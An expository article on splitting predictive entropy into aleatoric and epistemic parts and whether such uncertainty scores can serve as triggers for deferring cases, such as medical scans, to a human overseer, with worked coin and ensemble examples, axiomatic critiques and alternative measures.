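# Can entropy-based uncertainty measures tell an overseer when a model is out of its depth?

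## How entropy is split in two and used to call for help

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that assigns each prediction a number for how doubtful it is. These numbers can help people supervise automated systems, since they can rarely check every output. For example, a hospital that runs ten thousand scans a week through a classifier may have radiologists free to re-read only a few hundred. The easiest way to choose those scans is to use the classifier's own uncertainty score. If the score rises whenever the classifier is out of its depth, the hospital can send high-scoring scans to a radiologist and accept the classifier's output for the rest.

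Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, motivated the idea with the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016. The car's perception software had confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argued that if the software had been able to assign high uncertainty to that mistake, the system might have made a better decision and would likely have avoided the crash.

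Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the real spread of outcomes for a given input, which more training data would not remove. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the model's lack of knowledge about that spread, which more data could reduce. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, give coin flipping as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. A model that has seen a million flips of a fair coin still cannot predict the next one. A model that has never seen a particular bent coin does not know its odds, but could learn them from a few hundred flips. An overseer could not help with the fair coin but might know the bent one, so a score that isolated epistemic uncertainty would seem to be a good signal for when to call for help.

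### Entropy and its two parts

The usual way to isolate it starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ classes,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. That maximum is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.3 bits for ten.

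The entropy of a single prediction doesn't show why a model is uncertain. A model may give a coin a 50% chance of heads because its data include thousands of evenly split flips, or because it has no information about the coin, and both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit. To tell these cases apart, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) use a *second-order distribution* $Q$ in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Instead of one set of class probabilities $\theta$, the model gives a distribution over possible values of $\theta$, which represents its uncertainty about the right probabilities. If $Q$ is concentrated around one $\theta$, the model has little uncertainty about the odds, even if they are 50/50, whereas a broad $Q$ means that many different odds remain plausible.

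Averaging all the plausible predictions, weighted by $Q$, gives one overall prediction for the outcome $Y$. A standard result of information theory then splits its entropy exactly:

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[H(Y \mid \theta)\big] + I(Y;\theta).$$

The left-hand side, the *total score*, is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the conditional entropy, is the average entropy of the individual plausible predictions. It is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, because fixing any one $\theta$ removes doubt about the odds, so the remaining entropy must come from chance. This *aleatoric score* is an estimate based on the model's own predictions and may not match the true noise. The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the odds, which is how much we would expect learning the true odds to reduce uncertainty about the outcome. It also equals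 the average distance of the individual predictions from their mean, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This *epistemic score* therefore measures disagreement among plausible predictions, which is meant to indicate ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues accept the identity as mathematics but dispute these interpretations.

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task, and their disagreement stands in for $Q$. In a simple example with two models, each gives a probability that a scan shows a tumour.

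| Members' probabilities | Average | Total score | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

When both members predict 0.5, their predictions agree, so the whole bit goes to the aleatoric score. When one predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, so an overseer who saw only the total could not tell these two scans apart. But each member's own prediction is almost certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Those 0.08 bits go to the aleatoric score and the remaining 0.92 to the epistemic score.

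When both members give a tumour a probability of 0.99, every score is close to zero, even if the scan shows no tumour, because the formula doesn't use the true answer. This is a *silent failure*, in which the members confidently agree on a wrong answer. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why splitting the score doesn't help detect it. The aleatoric score is never negative, so the epistemic score can't exceed the total, which is low whenever the averaged prediction is confident. They make this point about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a network misclassify them. Attack algorithms raise the probability of a wrong class, which also lowers the entropy.

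### Where the plausible predictions come from

Nobody can compute $Q$ exactly for a neural network with millions of weights, so practitioners draw a few predictions and treat them as samples from it. A single ordinary network is not enough because it gives only one prediction for each input. That prediction is also the average, so the total and aleatoric scores are equal and the epistemic score is always zero. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe such a model as giving a false impression of full certainty about its probabilities.

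The most direct remedy is to train several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random weights, shuffle the data, and average the predicted probabilities. They use five networks by default. Each network trains on the whole training set, because giving each its own resampled portion made the results worse. The networks fit the same examples and so tend to agree near them, but training doesn't force them to agree elsewhere. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call these deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. The computation needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to the number of networks.

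Dropout takes less compute. Many networks switch off a random share of their units during training to avoid overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and runs the same input through repeatedly, so each pass acts as a slightly different model. Kendall and Gal used 50 passes per image. However, the samples all stay near one trained solution, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially on inputs far from the training data.

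The Laplace approximation also needs only one trained network. It fits a bell curve around the final weights and then samples weights from it. The curve is narrow in directions where small changes would quickly worsen the fit to the training data and wide where they would hardly matter. Most practical versions do this only for the last layer, which leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract. Evidential networks avoid sampling by using a single network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution in one pass. In their basic form, they tend to be overconfident on inputs very far from the training data.

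The choice among these methods affects the split. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues fitted the same kind of network with several approximations and compared the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the gold standard. One setting of their approximation divided the uncertainty much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, but other settings, including the widely used variational Bayes, did not. An epistemic score therefore depends on the sampling method as well as the model, and two teams can get different scores from the same data and formula.

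Language models write sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so they can word the same answer in many ways. Researchers therefore often use *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures the entropy over those groups.

### From choosing data to calling for help

The epistemic score is much older than deep learning. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley adapted Shannon's work to measure how much information an experiment provides about an unknown parameter. He used it to design experiments whose object was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians still use the quantity widely, including for prior distributions and optimal designs. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) calls it Lindley's measure.

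In 1992 David MacKay proposed the same measure for active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, credit him and other earlier researchers with the goal, and made it easier to compute for complex models. The goal is to pick the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this directly means updating the model for every possible label of every candidate input, then measuring entropy in a space with many, sometimes infinitely many, dimensions. But mutual information is symmetric, so a label gives as much information about the parameters as the parameters give about the label. Houlsby and colleagues used this to replace the hard calculation with a difference of two entropies over labels, which is the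 identity above rearranged. The best input is one where the model's overall prediction is uncertain but each setting of its parameters gives a confident prediction. They named the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), older work had arrived at the same term without the Bayesian framework, under the name query-by-committee.

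Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, used dropout to apply the rule to image networks. They started with 20 labelled handwritten digits and added ten at a time. To reach 5% error, the network needed 335 digits chosen by the epistemic score, compared with 835 chosen at random. Little of this reduction came from splitting the entropy, since choosing by the total score took 355 digits, and choosing by the simplest measure, one minus the probability of the top class, took 295. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) later used the epistemic score to choose which galaxies to label.

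Kendall and Gal had meanwhile made the two kinds of uncertainty familiar in computer vision, although their split for regression used variances, not entropies. Depeweg and colleagues then labelled the terms of the entropy identity aleatoric and epistemic. In one of their tests, the training data came from a noisy curve and clustered in three places. The epistemic score rose where the data were sparse, but the total score failed to pick out those regions. Choosing new data by the epistemic score gave clearly better models than choosing by the total on two of three artificial problems, and about equal ones on the third. In one of these problems, a simulation called wet-chicken, the epistemic score was highest in a corner where the system's behaviour was hard to learn, not in the corner with the fewest observations. This is the right behaviour for collecting data, but it also shows that the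 score does not simply measure how unusual an input is.

When the score is used as an alarm, a missed case lets an error through, whereas a poor choice in active learning wastes one label. Active learning also only requires ranking candidates within a pool, which in the digit experiment came from the same collection as the training data. An alarm has to judge each case as it arrives, including kinds that nobody collected. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) finds a mismatch even in active learning, because the score measures uncertainty about parameters and ignores which inputs the model will later have to predict. An ensemble could therefore score high on a question even if resolving it would not affect any prediction that anyone needs.

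### What a trigger should catch

A *trigger* is a rule that passes a case to an overseer when a score crosses a threshold. This handover is called *deferral*, or escalation. With a threshold of 0.5 bits on the epistemic score, only one of the three scans would go to the radiologist, the one on which the members gave 0.99 and 0.01. With the same threshold on the total score, the scan on which they gave 0.5 and 0.5 would go as well. Where to set the threshold depends on how much time the overseer has and how serious mistakes would be.

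It is harder to decide what the trigger should detect, because "out of its depth" can mean three things: the model's answer may be wrong, the input may be *unfamiliar*, meaning unlike the training data (out-of-distribution), or a person may be able to do better. These often occur together and are easy to confuse.

A model can also get a familiar input wrong and an unfamiliar one right. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It is close to the training data, but the model will often get it wrong, and a person may do no better. Its total score is high and its epistemic score is low, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs that used the total score would raise a false alarm. By contrast, a street photograph taken in fog may be unlike anything in the training set, and the model may still label it correctly.

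The identity doesn't include the accuracy of the person who would take over, so it can't be used to tell whether that person would do better than the model. If the model and the radiologist are each right on 60% of one group of scans, deferring takes the radiologist's time without reducing errors, however high the uncertainty score. On another group, the model may be right 90% of the time and the radiologist 99%. Deferring would then prevent nine errors in every hundred scans, even if the model's uncertainty score is low. A study can therefore show that a score detects errors or unfamiliar inputs without showing that acting on the score improves decisions.

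Most studies report detection performance as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three wrong answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and four right answers have scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The wrong answer has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The researcher decides what counts as positive. AUROC measures error detection if wrong answers are positive, as they are here, and detection of unfamiliar inputs if those are positive, so the same score on the same model can do well at one and badly at the other.

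AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It doesn't account for how common the positive cases are, which matters to an overseer. For example, a trigger might catch 80% of errors and also flag 10% of correct answers. If one answer in five is wrong, two thirds of the flagged answers are real errors. If one in a hundred is wrong, the share falls to about 7% and the overseer spends most of the review time on correct answers, though the AUROC can be the same in both situations.

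Averages are even less informative, because a trigger acts on individual images. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth in outdoor scenes. When they tested it on indoor scenes, the mean epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while the aleatoric variance barely changed. That supports the intended reading, but it doesn't show how much the scores of individual indoor and outdoor images overlap. The raw values also don't carry over between models. A copy trained on a quarter of the data averaged 7.73 on the familiar outdoor scenes, higher than the full model's average on indoor ones. In their test on labelling the parts of a scene, moving from streets to interiors raised the epistemic measure almost ninefold, but it also more than doubled the aleatoric measure, which should have stayed the same.

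*Rank correlation* helps show whether two scores carry different information by comparing how they order the same inputs. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If two scores order five inputs the same way except that the lowest two are swapped, the common Spearman version gives 0.9. If the aleatoric and epistemic scores have a rank correlation near 1, an overseer who can check a fixed number of cases will see almost the same ones whichever score is used. Kendall and Gal found some evidence of this overlap in 2017. When they discarded the most uncertain pixels first, accuracy improved along very similar curves whether the network modelled only aleatoric or only epistemic uncertainty. They suggested that either kind, when modelled alone, tends to compensate for the absence of the other.

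## Does mutual information measure ignorance? The mathematical objections

Using the epistemic score as an alarm assumes that disagreement among plausible predictions amounts to ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues examined this assumption by listing six properties, or axioms, that they thought measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have, then looking for second-order distributions $Q$ on which the entropy scores violate them. Their examples use a coin with an unknown chance $\theta$ of heads, because $Q$ is then a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1.

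| Axiom | What it requires | Do the entropy scores satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity (A0) | No score is below zero | Yes |
| Certainty (A1) | The epistemic score is zero when only one set of odds is plausible | Yes |
| Ignorance (A2) | The epistemic and total scores are highest when all odds are equally plausible | Total yes, epistemic no |
| Spread (A3) | Broadening $Q$ around the same average raises the epistemic and total scores | Epistemic yes, total stays the same |
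| Centre (A4) | Moving $Q$ towards equal odds, without changing its shape, raises the aleatoric and total scores | Total yes, aleatoric not always |
| Location (A5) | Moving $Q$ without changing its shape leaves the epistemic score the same | No |

The spread and centre axioms also have weak versions, which only require that the scores not fall. The table differs from the original paper on the spread axiom because the paper contains a mistake there, which most of its authors later corrected.

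### A coin that could have any bias

Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin and represents this with a uniform $Q$, which makes every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The averaged prediction is 50% heads, so the total score is 1 bit. The aleatoric score is the entropy of a coin averaged over all possible biases. The heads and tails terms of the entropy contribute equally, so

$$\int_0^1 H(\theta)\,d\theta = -2\int_0^1 \theta \log_2 \theta \,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72 .$$

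That leaves 0.28 bits for the epistemic score. The learner has never seen the coin land, yet under the formula most of the uncertainty counts as chance. Before any data arrive, Wimmer and colleagues would attribute all of the uncertainty to lack of knowledge.

Now suppose the learner is certain that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, and thinks each equally likely. The averaged prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But either coin would land the same way every time, so the aleatoric score is 0 and the epistemic score is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two outcomes. This learner has ruled out every bias between the two extremes and so seems to know more than the first learner, but its epistemic score is more than three times as high.

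Wimmer and colleagues concluded that mutual information measures "divergence or conflict" more than ignorance. The score is the average distance of the predictions from their mean, so it is largest when they sit at opposite extremes. A uniform belief about a coin's bias scores lower because it includes many biases close to the middle. The score reaches its maximum for a coin that is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails, because a single toss reveals which kind it is.

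After one toss, the second learner's epistemic score drops from 1 bit to 0, while the first learner's drops only from 0.28 to about 0.20. Further tosses would keep refining the first learner's estimate of the bias. The score measures how much the next outcome would reveal, which can be small even when there is a lot left to learn.

This affects which cases a trigger sends to the radiologist. If ten networks give a tumour probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, their epistemic score is about 0.27 bits. That is below the half-bit threshold used earlier for scans, so the case would not be sent, even though the networks have failed to narrow down the probability at all. If five networks gave 0 and five gave 1, the score would be 1 bit and the case would be sent.

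### Broadening a belief

Proposition 4 of the paper wrongly states that mutual information violates the spread axiom. If this were true, a learner could become less sure of the odds and get a lower epistemic score, which would be a serious fault in a measure meant to warn an overseer.

Wimmer and colleagues define a mean-preserving spread as adding random noise $Z$ to the odds $\Theta$, where the noise averages zero for every value of $\Theta$. This leaves the averaged prediction unchanged, and so the total score too. Entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. For example, replacing a plausible bias of 0.5 with an even mix of 0.3 and 0.7 lowers the average entropy from 1 bit to 0.88. In general, by Jensen's inequality,

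$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\Theta + Z)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[H(\Theta)\big] \quad\text{when}\quad \mathbb{E}[Z \mid \Theta] = 0 .$$

The aleatoric score therefore falls or stays the same. Since the total is fixed, any fall in the aleatoric score raises the epistemic score by the same amount. Entropy is strictly concave, so any real noise makes the epistemic score strictly higher, and mutual information satisfies even the strict version of the axiom.

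The paper's example doesn't show a violation either. It moves from an even belief in biases of 0.45 and 0.95 to a uniform belief over all biases. This lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it isn't a mean-preserving spread. The epistemic score also rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, as the authors wanted.

Four of the five original authors corrected the claim within a year, in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023). The paper notes in a footnote that the claim "seems to be incorrect" and proves the opposite in an appendix. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) still repeat the original claim.

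A related objection does hold. The total score fails the strict version of the axiom because it doesn't change when a belief broadens around the same average.

The correction also weakens the objection based on the ignorance axiom. Start with the uniform belief and replace each possible bias $\theta$ with a gamble that gives a two-headed coin with probability $\theta$ and a two-tailed coin otherwise. The chance of heads stays the same for every $\theta$, so this is a mean-preserving spread. It produces the belief that the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Any measure that always rises with spread must therefore be higher for this belief than for the uniform one. No measure can satisfy both the ignorance axiom and the strict spread axiom, so the gap between 0.28 and 1 follows from a property that Wimmer and colleagues require.

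### Moving the same disagreement

The objection based on the location axiom holds up better. Wimmer and colleagues compared a belief spread evenly over biases from 0.3 to 0.7 with one spread from 0.45 to 0.85. Both have a width of 0.4, so learners holding them seem equally well informed. They report epistemic scores of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Working out the integrals gives about 0.039 and 0.043, so the real gap is much smaller but in the same direction. They accept that location might reasonably affect uncertainty, but argue that the first belief should then score higher because it is centred on a fair coin, whereas its epistemic score is lower.

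The effect is larger with two-member ensembles. If the members give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the epistemic score is 0.03 bits. If they give 0.75 and 0.95, they are just as far apart but the score is 0.06 bits. A threshold of 0.05 bits would send only the second case to a person.

An approximation that Toure and Stephens derive shows why. When members disagree only slightly,

$$I(Y;\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_k)}{\bar\theta_k} ,$$

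where $\bar\theta_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ and the result is in natural units (1 unit is about 1.44 bits). Dividing by the average makes the same variance count for more when a class is rare. Toure and Stephens consider this useful. In medicine, the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of a dangerous disease can matter more than the difference between 48% and 52%. If they are right, violating the location axiom is sometimes an advantage, and whether it is one depends on the costs of the decision.

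Sale and colleagues (2023) also object that entropy has an upper limit. With two outcomes, total uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit, so an aleatoric score of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the epistemic score, however little the learner knows. Two networks that give the same outcome probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 disagree about which outcome is more likely, yet their epistemic score is only 0.12 bits. The number of networks also limits the epistemic score, because a prediction can't carry more information than it takes to identify which network made it. Five networks can therefore never score above $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits, even with a thousand classes. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic scores a finite set of samples can reach, and how these depend on the numbers of samples and classes.

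### Why ideal parts might not add up

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should equal the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Their argument applies to any measures, including ones that don't use entropy. Suppose that ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty both run from 0 to 1 for a coin. Before the first toss, the learner is as ignorant as possible, so both should equal 1. If the total is the sum, aleatoric uncertainty must be 0. But the coin may be fair, and a fair coin has the maximum aleatoric uncertainty.

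As the learner sees more tosses, epistemic uncertainty should shrink to zero and total uncertainty should fall to the level of the coin's true noise. The difference between them should rise to that same level. Wimmer and colleagues therefore suggest treating this difference as a lower bound on the noise. They also mention letting the total be less than the sum of its parts, or measuring the parts on different scales.

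The epistemic part of the entropy scores starts at 0.28 instead of 1. This violates the ignorance axiom, but it lets the scores add up without contradiction. The aleatoric score is also only the learner's estimate of the noise, so the identity doesn't imply that the coin's real noise is 0.72 bits. The argument shows that no scores can combine additivity, a shared scale and maximal epistemic uncertainty at the start. It is a reason to reject the entropy scores only for someone who would give up additivity to keep maximal epistemic uncertainty at the start.

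### Replies to the objections

One defence of additivity defines total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as losses. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) take total uncertainty to be the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve knowing only $Q$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of a forecaster who also knows the true odds. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, so the parts add up to the total by definition.

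Mutual information is this difference under *log loss*, which is $-\log_2 p$ when a forecaster gives probability $p$ to what happens. For the coin that could have any bias, a forecaster who knows only $Q$ loses 1 bit per toss, and one who knows the bias loses 0.72 on average, so learning the bias reduces the loss by 0.28 bits. For the two-headed or two-tailed coin, learning which one it is reduces the loss from 1 bit to 0. An overseer who knew the true odds would help more with the second coin, so the scores rank the two cases correctly for a trigger, provided that $Q$ is right.

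The main question is whether $Q$ is right. If a factory makes coins of every bias in equal numbers, someone who draws a coin from its output has good grounds for a uniform $Q$, and 0.72 bits is a fair estimate of the noise to expect. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may write down the same $Q$ without those grounds. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a second-order distribution can't distinguish these two cases. Mutual information is therefore the same in both, although only the first person has evidence to support that score.

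The ignorance axiom is also open to dispute, because it treats the uniform distribution as complete ignorance. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, note that a uniform belief over models normally gives a non-uniform belief over predictions, and a different one for each input. Similarly, a uniform belief about a coin's chance of heads is not uniform about its chance of two heads in a row, so what counts as complete ignorance depends on the quantity chosen. Sale and colleagues call the axiom "not without controversy" in their 2023 paper. A separate paper with the same main title, *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), replaces it with a criterion that makes epistemic uncertainty highest when the learner is evenly split between possibilities that would each make the outcome certain. By that standard, a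 score of 1 bit for the two-headed or two-tailed coin is correct.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reject the axiomatic approach altogether. In their view, people should choose a loss function that suits the problem and derive the uncertainty measures from it. They imagine outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions and charge the model according to how improbable those outcomes really are. With log loss, the expected charge is

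$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + I(Y;\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $\bar q$ is the averaged prediction and $p$ is the true distribution. The last two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric scores. The first is the gap between the averaged prediction and reality, which nobody can calculate from the model alone. The entropy split leaves it out.

Their analysis also shows that whether disagreement among ensemble members counts as "epistemic" depends on how people use the models, even though the formula for it stays the same. If an engineer will deploy one member without knowing which, the disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If the engineer deploys the average of all the members, no choice remains, and the disagreement becomes part of the average's own entropy. When Alamri and colleagues also treat the training data as random, the disagreement appears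 with a minus sign, as diversity that helps the ensemble.

This explains why different measures disagree, but someone still has to choose the loss, and an axiom such as location can help by showing what each choice implies. With log loss, the same gap between predictions counts for more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, while with squared error it counts equally everywhere.

### Replacement measures

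Despite the objections, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe the entropy split in 2026 as standard for active learning, for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer some cases. Researchers have proposed several other measures of the epistemic part. The table applies them to four beliefs about a coin's chance of heads. The units differ, so values can only be compared within a row.

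| Epistemic measure | Any bias | Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.75 or 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.28 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Variance (squared error) | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise divergence | 0.72 | infinite | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Upper minus lower entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Distance to nearest certainty | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

**Proper scoring rules** are losses that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Log loss is one and squared error is another. Hofman and colleagues use any such loss $\ell$ to define

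$$\mathrm{EU}_\ell(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[D_\ell(\bar\theta, \theta)\big],$$

where $D_\ell(\bar\theta,\theta)$ is the extra expected loss from predicting the average $\bar\theta$ when the true odds are $\theta$. Log loss gives mutual information again. Squared error gives the variance of $\theta$, which doesn't change when a belief moves without changing shape, so it repairs the location fault. It doesn't satisfy the ignorance axiom, since the two-headed or two-tailed coin still scores three times as high as the coin of any bias. Grünefeld and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that variance avoids all the violations they list for mutual information.

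The repair also creates a problem for rare classes. The variance of a probability that averages 1% can't exceed about 0.01, even if the members disagree as much as possible. Disagreement about a rare but dangerous diagnosis might therefore barely affect the score. For this reason, Toure and Stephens keep the division by the average and give each class its own score, $\mathrm{Var}(\theta_k)/(2\bar\theta_k)$.

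They tested their scores on about 40,000 retinal photographs from three public datasets, divided into training, validation and test sets. The task was to grade diabetic eye disease and defer uncertain cases. Among the photographs the model did not defer, they measured how often it mistook disease that needed treatment for a safe case. Across different deferral rates, a score based on the classes that needed treatment reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance baselines. Some of the gain over mutual information may arise because the score takes into account which classes matter, while ordinary mutual information does not. Across all their tasks, the method used to approximate $Q$ affected the results at least as much as the choice of measure.

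Satisfying more axioms doesn't necessarily make a measure a better detector either. Sale and colleagues (2023) compared how well variance and mutual information detect unfamiliar images, using ensembles of five networks. Across four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, the two measures' average AUROCs differed by at most 0.013. For example, in the test pairing clothing pictures with handwritten digits, variance scored 0.882 and mutual information 0.895.

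**Pairwise divergence** compares the members of an ensemble with one another instead of with their average. For $M$ members with predictions $\theta^{(i)}$, it is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\theta^{(i)} \,\|\, \theta^{(j)}\big).$$

This removes the ceiling, because the divergence has no upper limit. The coin that could have any bias now scores 0.72 bits, as much as its aleatoric score. But the new measure emphasizes conflict even more, since it becomes infinite if one member gives zero probability to an outcome to which another gives a positive probability. It also keeps the location fault, as the last two columns of the table show.

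**Credal sets** abandon the second-order distribution. A credal set $C$ contains every set of odds that the learner considers plausible, without saying how plausible each one is. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe one measure that subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest:

$$\mathrm{EU}(C) = \max_{\theta\in C} H(\theta) - \min_{\theta\in C} H(\theta).$$

A learner who knows nothing about a coin treats every bias as possible, so the entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit. The aleatoric score is the lowest entropy, 0, and the epistemic score is 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues wanted complete ignorance to be scored this way, with the aleatoric part serving as a lower bound.

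However, these sets usually also contain every mixture of their members. A set containing the two-headed and two-tailed coins then includes every bias in between, so the measure gives this belief the same score as complete ignorance. The location fault gets worse, with two intervals of equal width scoring 0.03 and 0.52. An older alternative, the generalised Hartley measure, avoids this fault because for a coin it equals the width of the interval of plausible biases. But one outlying network can widen the interval as much as several can, and the aleatoric part has to be calculated by subtraction. Hofman and colleagues report that measures obtained by subtraction violate most of the desirable properties, and that nobody has found a fully satisfactory additive split for credal sets.

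**Distance-based measures** treat epistemic uncertainty as the distance between $Q$ and the nearest state of certainty about the odds:

$$\mathrm{EU}_d(Q) = \min_{\theta}\, d(Q, \delta_\theta),$$

where $\delta_\theta$ is a belief that puts all its weight on one value $\theta$. The table uses the average distance that probability has to move along the scale from 0 to 1. Shifting a belief doesn't change this distance, so the location fault disappears. The two-headed or two-tailed coin still scores twice as high as the coin of any bias, which fits the criterion of maximal ambiguity between certain outcomes but not the original ignorance axiom.

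For predictions of numerical quantities, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes measures based on the regions where a distribution is most concentrated. They satisfy a revised list of axioms, including location and the weak version of spread for the epistemic part, but some mean-preserving spreads lower the measured total uncertainty.

None of the five measures in the table detects a silent failure, since all of them are zero when the members give identical predictions.

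## What the two parts estimate, and why a model's beliefs cannot certify themselves

The replacement measures above mostly start from a set of plausible predictions and differ in how they turn that set into a number. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) starts instead from a decision that someone has to make. Its definition of uncertainty doesn't need a second-order distribution and helps explain what the entropy scores estimate.

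### Uncertainty as the cost of the best available action

Suppose someone must choose an action $a$ without knowing a fact $z$, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. A loss function $\ell(a,z)$ gives the cost of each action in each case. After $n$ training examples, the model gives probabilities $p_n(z)$. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under those probabilities:

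$$h[p_n] = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_n}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

This extends the loss-based definition in the previous section from forecasts to any action. Guessing a number under squared error gives the variance, because the best guess is the mean. Reporting probabilities under log loss gives the Shannon entropy, because the best report is $p_n$ itself.

Entropy may not suit the hospital's decision. Suppose a missed tumour counts as a loss of 10 and an unnecessary biopsy as a loss of 1. If the model gives a tumour a probability of 50%, the best action is a biopsy, with an expected loss of 0.5. At 10%, a biopsy is still slightly better than waiting, but its expected loss is 0.9. Measured by the expected loss of the best action, the 10% scan is more uncertain, but entropy is higher for the 50% scan (1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits).

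### What counts as reducible

The next step is to ask how much of this uncertainty more data would remove. A single new observation can increase it. If a learner starts with a uniform belief about a coin's bias and sees one head, the entropy of its prediction falls from 1 bit to 0.92. If the next toss is a tail, the entropy returns to 1 bit. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore average over the data that the world might really produce, and let the amount of data grow without limit:

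$$h[p_n] = \underbrace{h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}} .$$

The result depends on the loss, the learning method and the plan for gathering data. It applies to any method that turns data into predictions, including a single ordinary network. Such a network always has an epistemic score of zero, even though more training might greatly improve its predictions.

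Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example of how much the plan for gathering data matters. All the training inputs come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training data contain no information about the hidden bit, so the ideal epistemic score for a question about the second region stays at 1 bit however many training examples the learner sees. A single label from the second region would reduce it to zero.

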